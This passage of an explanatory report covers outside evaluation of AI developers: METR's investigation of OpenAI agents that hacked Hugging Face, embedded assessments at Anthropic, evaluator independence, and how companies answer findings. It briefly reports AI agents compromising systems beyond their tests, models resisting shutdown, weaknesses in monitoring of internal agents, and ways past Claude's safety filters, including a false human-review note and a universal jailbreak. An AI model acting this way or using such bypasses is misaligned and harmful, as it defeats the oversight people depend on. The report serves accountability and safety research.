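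OpenAI also decided what they could investigate. It excluded earlier training incidents, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's response. Their report is therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of why OpenAI failed to stop them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the researchers' 91-page report. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims. OpenAI had used METR's findings in its own analysis, so agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would provide.

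Working on site still helped. When the researchers pointed out that their set of transcripts was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a larger one. On their last visit, they learned that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent. Evaluators who had received one batch of files and no further access might well have published that mistake.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited the researchers to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private version had more than 100. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. A commenter on the copy of the report posted to the LessWrong forum, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the same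 access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to host outside evaluators, and on October 15 the company announced that it had started with METR. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

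Some safety information could help malicious users or competitors, so Anthropic wants evaluators to examine it privately and publish their conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

The terms are better for METR than those of the earlier projects. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

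The last category could still cover a lot, because evidence about how quickly a company is improving its models often reveals something about how it builds them. A rule that sounds narrow may therefore hide much of the evidence on the most important question.

### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR's first major assessment from inside Anthropic appeared on November 5, 2026. The work began on August 12, two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, and lasted just over eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

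METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The table shows how the estimate depends on the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
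| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

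METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace rose to 1.9 times the earlier rate, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without it. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers at Anthropic described early signs of such contributions.

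AP (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. This summary is fair, but METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and was uncertain how closely that matched real-world progress.

Small differences between the estimates matter a great deal. Cotra points out that better models come from both more computing power and better algorithms. Suppose that training compute grows at rate c and algorithms improve at rate s, so that overall progress is c + s. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, then speeding up overall progress by a factor g requires speeding up algorithmic progress by

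g + (g − 1)c / s

If c and s were equal before, algorithmic progress has to triple for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so their labour has to speed up by more than that. Under the simple assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up nine times, the square of three. Cotra estimates about four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten times by now because good ideas get harder to find.

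The same formula gives a labour speedup of about 8 times for METR's estimate of 1.9, but only about 3 times for its estimate of 1.4. METR's public evidence isn't enough to tell which estimate is closer to the truth, and the assumption about labour and experiments could also be wrong.

### What readers can rely on

METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about forecasts and possible bottlenecks. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The October terms allow less redaction, perhaps because METR had started this work before then.

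Readers can be fairly confident that the conclusions are METR's own, because METR could share its main findings freely and had the right to disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. Readers also have the index estimates, with their ranges, and METR's list of what it could not discuss.

Outsiders can't fully check the 1.9 figure because it depends on scores for unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at the old rate. But Anthropic had already given an estimate of about 1.7 in a system card, and adding the latest internal models raised it to 1.9.

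METR's judgement about causes was therefore its more important contribution, because a faster pace is much more worrying if AI is driving it. It is also the part readers can check least, since Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. Another expert who saw all the data might reasonably reach a figure well above or below 80%.

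Anthropic also kept control over what METR could examine. Midway through the assessment, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion, so its report doesn't support anything Anthropic has said about that division. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that member's work.

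### Designing an embedded assessment

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) sets out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator need to settle before they start. The table gives the main options and the paper's recommendations, which focus on the risks of using AI inside the company.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of AI agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, model alignment | At least these three areas |
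| How can they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of comparable employees |
| How long does the assessment last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| When does it take place? | At the developer's discretion, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
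| What are the terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreement on all of these in advance |
| What becomes public? | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body or a government | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board or a similar body |

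The investigation at OpenAI fell well short of these recommendations because it lasted six days, covered one incident and gave the researchers no way to query the model. Anthropic's October arrangement comes closer to them, especially on access and publication. In the November assessment, however, Anthropic redacted so much of the important evidence that the published report could not fully explain how METR reached its conclusions. The paper recommends that a detailed public report include the supporting evidence, but it also allows developers to redact sensitive information, and some findings may rest almost entirely on such information.

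The paper also considers the risks to developers. Evaluators on site may overhear conversations or see projects outside the scope of their work, and some of this knowledge would be valuable to a competitor. Companies can supervise the evaluators, keep them away from unrelated projects and restrict what they take home. They could also require a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor. Employees can often move straight to a rival, so an evaluator under strict rules might be less of a risk than the company's own staff.

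Evaluators may also find something embarrassing or illegal, and a court could order them to hand over their records. A court once made the bank Capital One produce a consultant's report on a security breach. While embedded assessments remain voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing outside scrutiny, so it falls on the careful ones. The paper suggests that a developer could have the right to withdraw before publication, but this would let companies leave silently, the same problem that weakened METR's pilot.

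Hosting evaluators also takes staff time, for example to vet them, set up their equipment and answer their questions. According to the paper, the benefits should substantially outweigh the drawbacks. That is plausible because incidents can also disrupt a developer's work. OpenAI, for example, temporarily slowed its model development after the Hugging Face incident. But there have been too few embedded assessments to measure how many incidents they prevent. The burden may be heavier for the evaluators, which are small organisations. Each person they send to a developer has less time for testing models before release.

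### Whether access produces evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published after the companies had promised to let evaluators in, discusses how to make sure that the results are useful. Access doesn't guarantee this, because an evaluator can spend months in a company's offices and still ask the wrong questions or accept a weak explanation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, similarly said of the October arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

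The assessments so far partly support this objection. At OpenAI, the researchers had far more data than they could read, and they needed to run experiments because they couldn't have learned how the model behaved under different conditions from more transcripts alone. At Anthropic, METR had enough evidence to form an opinion but couldn't show most of the best evidence to anyone else.

Access is just as necessary despite this objection. Even an expert outsider could not have reconstructed the agents' message board from OpenAI's public products. Access also led to evidence in the three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring, where the company could check each weakness for itself. Judgements about broad questions, such as how much AI is speeding up research, are harder to check. A second evaluator with the same access could at least show how much the answer depends on who is judging.

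### Other companies

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI had not announced a plan for this by October 19, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). The company has hosted METR and Redwood Research for a second project, a three-week exercise that found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. The findings apply to the monitoring system up to and including July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

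Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for embedded assessments, but this commits them to very little. In early December 2026, METR's home page featured work inside Anthropic and OpenAI but no comparable work inside any other developer. It also listed Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. Other evaluators may have arrangements they haven't made public.

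Meta would be an obvious candidate. In August 2026, news outlets reported that a badly configured test had let one of its models reach the internet and compromise another company's systems.

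## How independent the evaluators are

The METR staff inside Anthropic use the company's laptops and offices, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. Their findings are most useful if they are free to displease the company. Other evaluators have the same problem to some degree, because nearly all of them depend on developers, governments or a few donors for money, models or staff.

### Who pays

METR gets most of its funding from donations. It lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation among its donors, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies. An earlier policy, which METR's founder described in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, allowed such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and stayed below half of METR's funding.

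METR accepts free use of developers' models, as it did for the Hugging Face investigation. If a developer withdrew this support, METR could use donations to pay for access to public models, but it could not buy access to unreleased ones.

Donors can create conflicts too. The UK's AI Security Institute has given money to METR and has arranged for METR to review the transcripts of the institute's July 2026 incident, so METR will be judging one of its own funders. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), more than two and a half times the foundation's largest grant to Epoch in 2025. Such grants make it easier for Epoch to do without developers' support, which it accepted when OpenAI funded FrontierMath, but they leave it heavily dependent on one foundation.

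Government institutes have the most secure funding. According to Brundage and colleagues, the British institute has a budget of £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff. It doesn't need developers' money, though ministers can cut its budget or change its priorities.

Commercial testers may be paid by the companies they test. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, a tester may suspect that the next contract does. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. A firm that worked only for AI developers would need at least seven equally large clients to keep each below 15%. Because so few companies build the most advanced models, Brundage and colleagues think AI auditors may need a higher limit or other kinds of work.

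Brundage and colleagues also discuss funding audits through insurers, a pool run by a regulator, or an industry-wide levy, instead of having the audited company pay. Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have good reason to want an honest audit. But their losses stop at the policy limit, so they have less reason to care about catastrophes that cause damage far above it. There is little evidence on which funding arrangement works best. Brundage and colleagues didn't choose one, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026.

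### Anthropic and Accenture

In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the partnership, which includes trying to break the models' safeguards and assessing the models' alignment.

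A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year, roughly twice the British institute's budget. But the companies describe the money as investment in capacity, so it would be wrong to read it as a fee from Anthropic to Accenture.

Anthropic will fund the work directly. It said the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that it was paying because neither existed yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, and in December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with the company and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025).

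Anthropic's payments would probably be a small share of Accenture's large revenue, so Accenture could easily pass a 10% test. Their joint business is a bigger problem, because Accenture makes money by helping companies use Claude and a damning report could hurt its own sales. In its favour, Accenture knows how businesses use these models in practice, and it has many other clients who might leave if it published a report that hid Claude's faults.

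### How access could soften a report

Evaluators need developers' cooperation to test the next model. Brundage and colleagues argue that this may put evaluators under implicit pressure to avoid findings that could make them lose access. Even without threats or lies, an evaluator might use milder wording, leave out a finding it could have defended, or decide not to ask for an awkward document. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that evaluators may become friends with a developer's staff or hope to work there.

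It is hard to tell whether evaluators have softened their reports. Brundage and colleagues argue from incentives and don't identify a softened report. But outsiders can't distinguish a softened report from an honest one with mild conclusions, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none.

Access doesn't seem to stop evaluators from publishing criticism that companies would rather not see. METR said in November 2026 that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold, weeks after the company announced employee-like access. The British institute published a detailed account of Mythos 5's attack on a real software project, although Anthropic had already released a model without submitting it for testing.

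On the other hand, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall judgement of the risk in all five risk report reviews described earlier, even when it had serious objections to the reasoning. The simplest explanation is that the risk was low, but an evaluator under pressure might also object freely to details while accepting the overall conclusion. Publishing the original review next to the revised one, as METR did for Claude Opus 4.6, helps to rule out the possibility that the evaluator softened its criticism after the developer saw a draft, but not that it did so earlier.

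Contracts can restrict a report more directly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in November. Readers know this only because METR had secured the right to tell them.

### The dispute over personal ties

In September 2026, as AI companies were promising to give evaluators access, critics attacked some evaluators for being too close to the people they would be judging. They singled out individuals at METR for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry that AI could cause a catastrophe.

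One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

That reply addresses the board seat but not the wider complaint about a close social circle, which METR doesn't deny. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. The blogger also argues that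 METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

The two kinds of ties would probably bias an evaluator in different directions. Having friends at a company is a reason to go easy on it, while believing that AI is very dangerous is a reason to be harsh. These biases don't necessarily cancel out, since an evaluator could exaggerate the danger of AI in general and still be too trusting of the one company it considers responsible.

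AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the most advanced models. Many experts also own shares in AI companies, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly.

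*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* opposes banning evaluators who have past connections to a developer, and favors disclosing those connections instead. It also discusses waiting periods before evaluators join a company they have assessed. Evaluators could also rotate between companies, although new evaluators would take time to learn each company's systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who does not directly own shares in that developer.

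This last idea seems the most promising, because the shortage of experts is a better reason to compromise on independence for some jobs than for others. Finding a hole in a system that monitors AI agents may require someone who has built such a system. Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable requires less specialised knowledge, so someone from outside the circle could lead that part with advice from experts.

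Some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing evaluators too closely tied to the top companies. But Curi reports that the White House wants the industry to find ways to police itself, which would be even less independent. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Competitors would have little reason to be lenient, but they would benefit from making each other look bad.

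### Minimum conditions for evaluators

On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, a group of evaluators published an open letter about what makes embedded evaluation credible. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories and sets five conditions:

- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
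- **Different viewpoints.** Each company hosts several evaluation organisations and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators explain their methods, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence after a time-limited redaction process.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Companies don't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them, and evaluators can count on their funding in such cases.
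- **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

Accenture doesn't appear to meet the first condition, because of its joint business with Anthropic. METR comes closer. The letter might not have prevented the November redactions, though, because it lets companies protect critical intellectual property, which is close to the reason Anthropic gave.

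Several signatories run evaluation organisations that would get more work if companies followed the letter. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have less obvious reasons to favour it.

### Levels of assurance

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest can still be wrong if it has to take the company's word for the important facts. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which indicate how much an audit could have found. The last column gives their January 2026 estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assume large investments soon.

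| Level | Duration | Access | What it offers | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, some internal information | Finds glaring problems in one system | Already |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the model's workings, safety documents, computing records, interviews | Checks some of the company's tests and its wider practices | Early to mid-2026 |
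| 3. High | Years | Full access to all models, authority to examine anything | Finds subtler errors and some deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, several separate teams | Rules out significant deception | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend level 1 for developers of advanced models in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At both levels, an auditor may catch honest mistakes but is less likely to catch a company that sets out to deceive it.

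METR's November assessment of Anthropic was close to level 2 in its length and access. But level 2 includes records of how a company allocates its computing power, and Anthropic dropped the planned check of how it divided that power between safety and other work. At level 3, METR could have done the check anyway.

### Testing without permission

Researchers who test a public product without asking its developer can be the most independent evaluators, because they have no special access to lose. But they may have to break the developer's terms of use, and the developer could then close their accounts or sue.

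Some safeguards are hard to test if the developer knows which accounts belong to testers. For example, a developer's monitoring should detect a criminal who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and sends them from several accounts. If the developer treats the testers' accounts differently, the test won't show how well the monitoring works on everyone else.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments and developers to create safe harbours, legal protections for people who do safety research in good faith and follow established practices. One objection is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Tests can also hurt bystanders, as happened in July when a model sent harmful files to real people during a test by the British institute. Bystanders could still sue if a safe harbour protected researchers only from claims by the developer whose product they test.

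Invited evaluators may need protection too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests writing a safe harbour into their contracts and preserving their whistleblower rights, because evaluators who fear a lawsuit might test less or soften their conclusions. Even a generous safe harbour would not help uninvited researchers study unreleased models, so it can't replace access inside the companies.

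### Laws and pledges

The table compares the main laws and pledges on outside evaluation. For the European code and the White House accord, the third column describes current practice.

| Measure | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer | The developer or the evaluator's own funders | Outside evaluation, for companies that sign, if they can find a qualified evaluator |
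| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Presumably the developer | A yearly independent audit of compliance |
| California | Not settled | Not settled | Mandatory audits were still a goal in October 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | The federal government, which does the testing | Taxpayers | Nothing for developers, who take part voluntarily |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer or the evaluator's own funders | A pledge only |

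The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Companies don't have to sign it, but those that sign and comply are presumed to be meeting the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues. The code makes an exception for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator, so the more strictly anyone defines "independent", the fewer evaluators will qualify and the more often a company can go without one.

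Illinois has the firmest requirement of the five. Under SB 315, large developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the relevant section of the law. They must also publish a framework that includes a description of how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A compliance audit is different from a test of a model, and a company might pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

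California had not settled its approach by October, when News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that the state wanted mandatory audits and that lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do and what can go wrong.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, directs national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. Developers who take part give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake.

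The Federation proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres do not rely on money from AI developers, so they would be more independent of the companies than most evaluators are. But they already work for the government agencies whose judgements they would be checking, which would make them less independent of the government.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits companies to less than the Illinois law does. Anthropic, which signed it, says the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could arguably keep that promise by hiring a firm like Accenture.

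The developer picks its own evaluator in all of these arrangements except the executive order and whatever California decides. Brundage and colleagues warn that this has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and they suggest standard contracts to make it harder for companies to shop around for a friendly evaluator.

Independence is not enough if the evaluator has to answer the wrong question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For instance, if someone complained about a harm, a company could point to a narrow audit it had passed, even if the auditor never looked for that harm. The Center's example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

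## What companies and governments do with the findings

Companies rarely say in public that they fixed a problem because an outside evaluator found it. The Belfer Center researchers who counted 449 evaluation reports also looked for companies' responses to the findings. For 154 of the 179 findings (86.0%) that met their criteria for significant risk, they found no publicly documented response that was specific and proportionate.

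### What counted as a response

The researchers used developers' own safety frameworks to select 211 adverse findings from the study's 1,120. Companies cannot easily dismiss that selection, but the frameworks mostly cover catastrophic risks, so a finding about biased answers might not have qualified. The researchers had also set criteria for significant risk in advance, and 179 of the 211 findings met them.

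For a response to count, the company had to make a specific change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It also had to document the change publicly and explicitly credit the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings (14%) received a response that met these criteria and was proportionate to the risk.

In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. According to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers first thought that existing protections made the flaws "useless" to an attacker. The testers then combined the flaws with a known method of hijacking AI agents and could take over another user's agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day and credited CAISI in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

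OpenAI's public commitments after AISI's July 2026 incident would probably fall short, because they change how people run tests but don't change the model that misbehaved. OpenAI learned of the incident from AISI on August 3 and promised better monitoring of hacking tests, clearer conditions for stopping them and clearer procedures for reporting incidents. Clearer reporting procedures were a reasonable goal, since AISI had discovered the problem six days before it told the company.

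### Fixes that the study could miss

A company can fail to meet the study's definition by ignoring a finding, fixing the problem silently, or announcing a fix without crediting the evaluator. The 86% (154 of 179 findings) includes all three cases. Companies could have dealt with most of the findings, but they would have had to fix a large share of the 154, at least 65 (42%), silently or without crediting the evaluator.

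Companies have ordinary reasons to keep quiet about flaws and fixes. Attackers can use a description of a fix to look for similar weaknesses, and admitting a flaw may lead to a lawsuit. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a problem may disappear with the next version without anyone writing about it.

It can be hard to tell what led a company to improve a model, as with Claude Mythos 5. AISI made the July incident public in August, and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, did far better in AISI's follow-up scenarios. If the improvement is real, Anthropic may have made it because of the incident or may already have been working on the problem, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

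Fixes made before release are especially likely to be missing from counts of published adverse findings. If a tester privately reports a flaw and the developer repairs it before launch, the finding may never be published. Leaving out these fixes makes companies look more unresponsive than they are. However, private findings that a company ignored are missing too, and an evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish will find those the hardest to report.

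Companies also had less than three months to answer the newest findings, because the reports run to August 2026 and the study appeared on November 18. The findings aren't independent of one another either, since one improved filter could resolve several findings about the same weakness and one neglected report could leave several unanswered.

The study looked for documented changes, so the 25 responses may also include some that didn't work.

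Rerunning the original tests on current models would partly show whether companies act on evaluators' findings. If an attack from 2025 still works, the company has not fixed the weakness. If the attack fails, the company has probably fixed it, though the result can't show whether it did so because of the evaluator's report.

### Fixes credited to outside testers

Developers and government institutes have described several changes that followed outside tests. Before release, CAISI and UK AISI tested models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 with several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters for detecting attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic reports that a false note claiming a human had reviewed the material could get past the filters, and that it has fixed this flaw. The testers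 also found a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of blocking that one attack.

NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, agrees that OpenAI and Anthropic made concrete security improvements because of CAISI's work. Its confirmation is useful because its own staff found the flaws, but it refers readers to the companies' blog posts for details.

During the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, to find out when Claude might give outdated information about voting. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company then added a banner that sent people with election questions to sources such as TurboVote.

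The table adds three cases from earlier sections.

| What the outsiders found | What the company changed | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in ChatGPT Agent (CAISI) | Fixed the flaws | OpenAI, with general support from NIST |
| Ways past Claude's filters (CAISI and UK AISI) | Repaired and restructured the filters | Anthropic, with general support from NIST |
| Weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored internal agents (METR and Redwood Research) | Fixed those affecting systems in use | OpenAI only |
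| Weaknesses in OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss (outside reviewers) | Revised the procedure | Readers, in part |
| Outdated election information from Claude (Institute for Strategic Dialogue) | Added a banner | Anyone who used Claude.ai at the time |
| Gaps in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR) | Revised the report | METR, which reviewed both versions |

Outsiders can fully verify only the last two of these six changes. They can partly verify the gpt-oss case by comparing the published method with OpenAI's record of which recommendations it had adopted.

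The two verifiable changes were to a website and a document. The three changes to security systems matter more for preventing serious harm, but the public mostly has to rely on the companies' own accounts of them. Publishing the full details could help attackers, so the practical solution is for the original tester to repeat the attack and say publicly whether it still works.

All six changes came from evaluators working with the company. This doesn't prove that companies ignore other researchers, since they are more likely to write blog posts about their partnerships. But uninvited researchers may not know whom to contact, and companies have less reason to credit them. *FLARE-AI* argues that policy discussions often focus on pre-release testing by developers and their contractors, and so overlook independent researchers. These researchers are far more numerous and can react quickly when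 a problem appears after launch.

### What governments did

The Belfer Center researchers found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%. Only one of the 40 involved binding action. The others presumably include weaker uptake, such as a government citing a finding in its guidance.

The policy figure (19%) is higher than the company figure (14%), but governments were not necessarily more responsive. The policy figure includes 32 findings that did not meet the criteria for significant risk, and citing a finding is much easier than fixing a model.

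Policy changes are probably even harder to attribute to particular findings. Lawmakers usually respond to a body of evidence and to public pressure, so evaluators may have a large influence on a law that mentions none of their results. The US executive order of June 2026 that created a classified test of hacking ability followed many outside reports of rapid progress in that area, but it would be hard to trace to any one of them. Governments also tend to write rules for all developers, so they are unlikely to take a separate binding action for each finding about a particular model. Even so, one binding case is very few for more than three years of testing.

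Some critics think evaluation is the wrong way to influence policy. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by a member of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluators have a broken theory of how their work will lead to change. It also objects that evaluations shift the burden of proof, so that outsiders must show a model is dangerous when the company should have to show it is safe. ControlAI has found a public warning by leading experts about extinction more useful than technical results, and it now rarely mentions evaluation organisations.

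The group still uses some test results, including a report by Palisade on models resisting shutdown. Palisade is not an AI developer, so its report is third-party evidence. The finding is also easy to explain to a politician, unlike a score on a virology test. Evaluators who want to influence policy may need to produce more results like this, though the easiest result to explain is not always the most important.

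The objection about the burden of proof is stronger. A company can cite a favourable outside test when it launches a model, and if it doesn't have to respond to an unfavourable one, that test may do it little harm. Evaluation could then reassure the public more than it should, even if every test was honest.

### What other industries require

AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, according to Brundage and colleagues. The Belfer Center study compares the accountability structures of AI evaluators with those of oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up would make AI companies respond more consistently.

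An AI evaluator who finds a serious flaw usually lacks a drug regulator's power to demand an answer, set a deadline, check the repair or come back later to see whether the flaw has returned. When the US Food and Drug Administration sends a manufacturer a warning letter, it normally asks for a written answer within 15 working days. It can then inspect the factory again, and it closes the case once it is satisfied with the corrections.

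Governments could require a response to evaluators' findings without requiring compliance, as the US does with some crash investigation findings. The National Transportation Safety Board can't force anyone to adopt its safety recommendations, but the transportation secretary must answer those addressed to the Department of Transportation within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The board tracks whether the response was acceptable.

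A duty to respond to findings would probably suit AI better for now than a duty to fix every reported problem, because many findings are uncertain. Suppose a model attacked in a third of an evaluator's scenarios but usually said the scenarios were fake. The developer might have good reasons not to retrain the model, and a duty to respond would require the company to explain them. A duty to fix every problem would be much harder to justify, and it could also make companies less willing to give evaluators access while doing so remains voluntary.

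OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in a day, so a deadline would have made no difference. A deadline would help more with findings that are expensive to address or embarrassing to discuss. Verification and follow-up would be useful even when the company acts quickly, because a hurried fix may block one version of an attack and leave a similar one open.

Evaluators could put some pressure on developers by setting a publication date. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. Evaluators with early access to a model may have given up that option by letting the developer approve what they publish. One of the contract excerpts from OpenAI, though, ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets, and allows noncommercial research based on the publicly available version. An evaluator under those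 terms could repeat the test after release and publish the result, but by then people would already be using the model.

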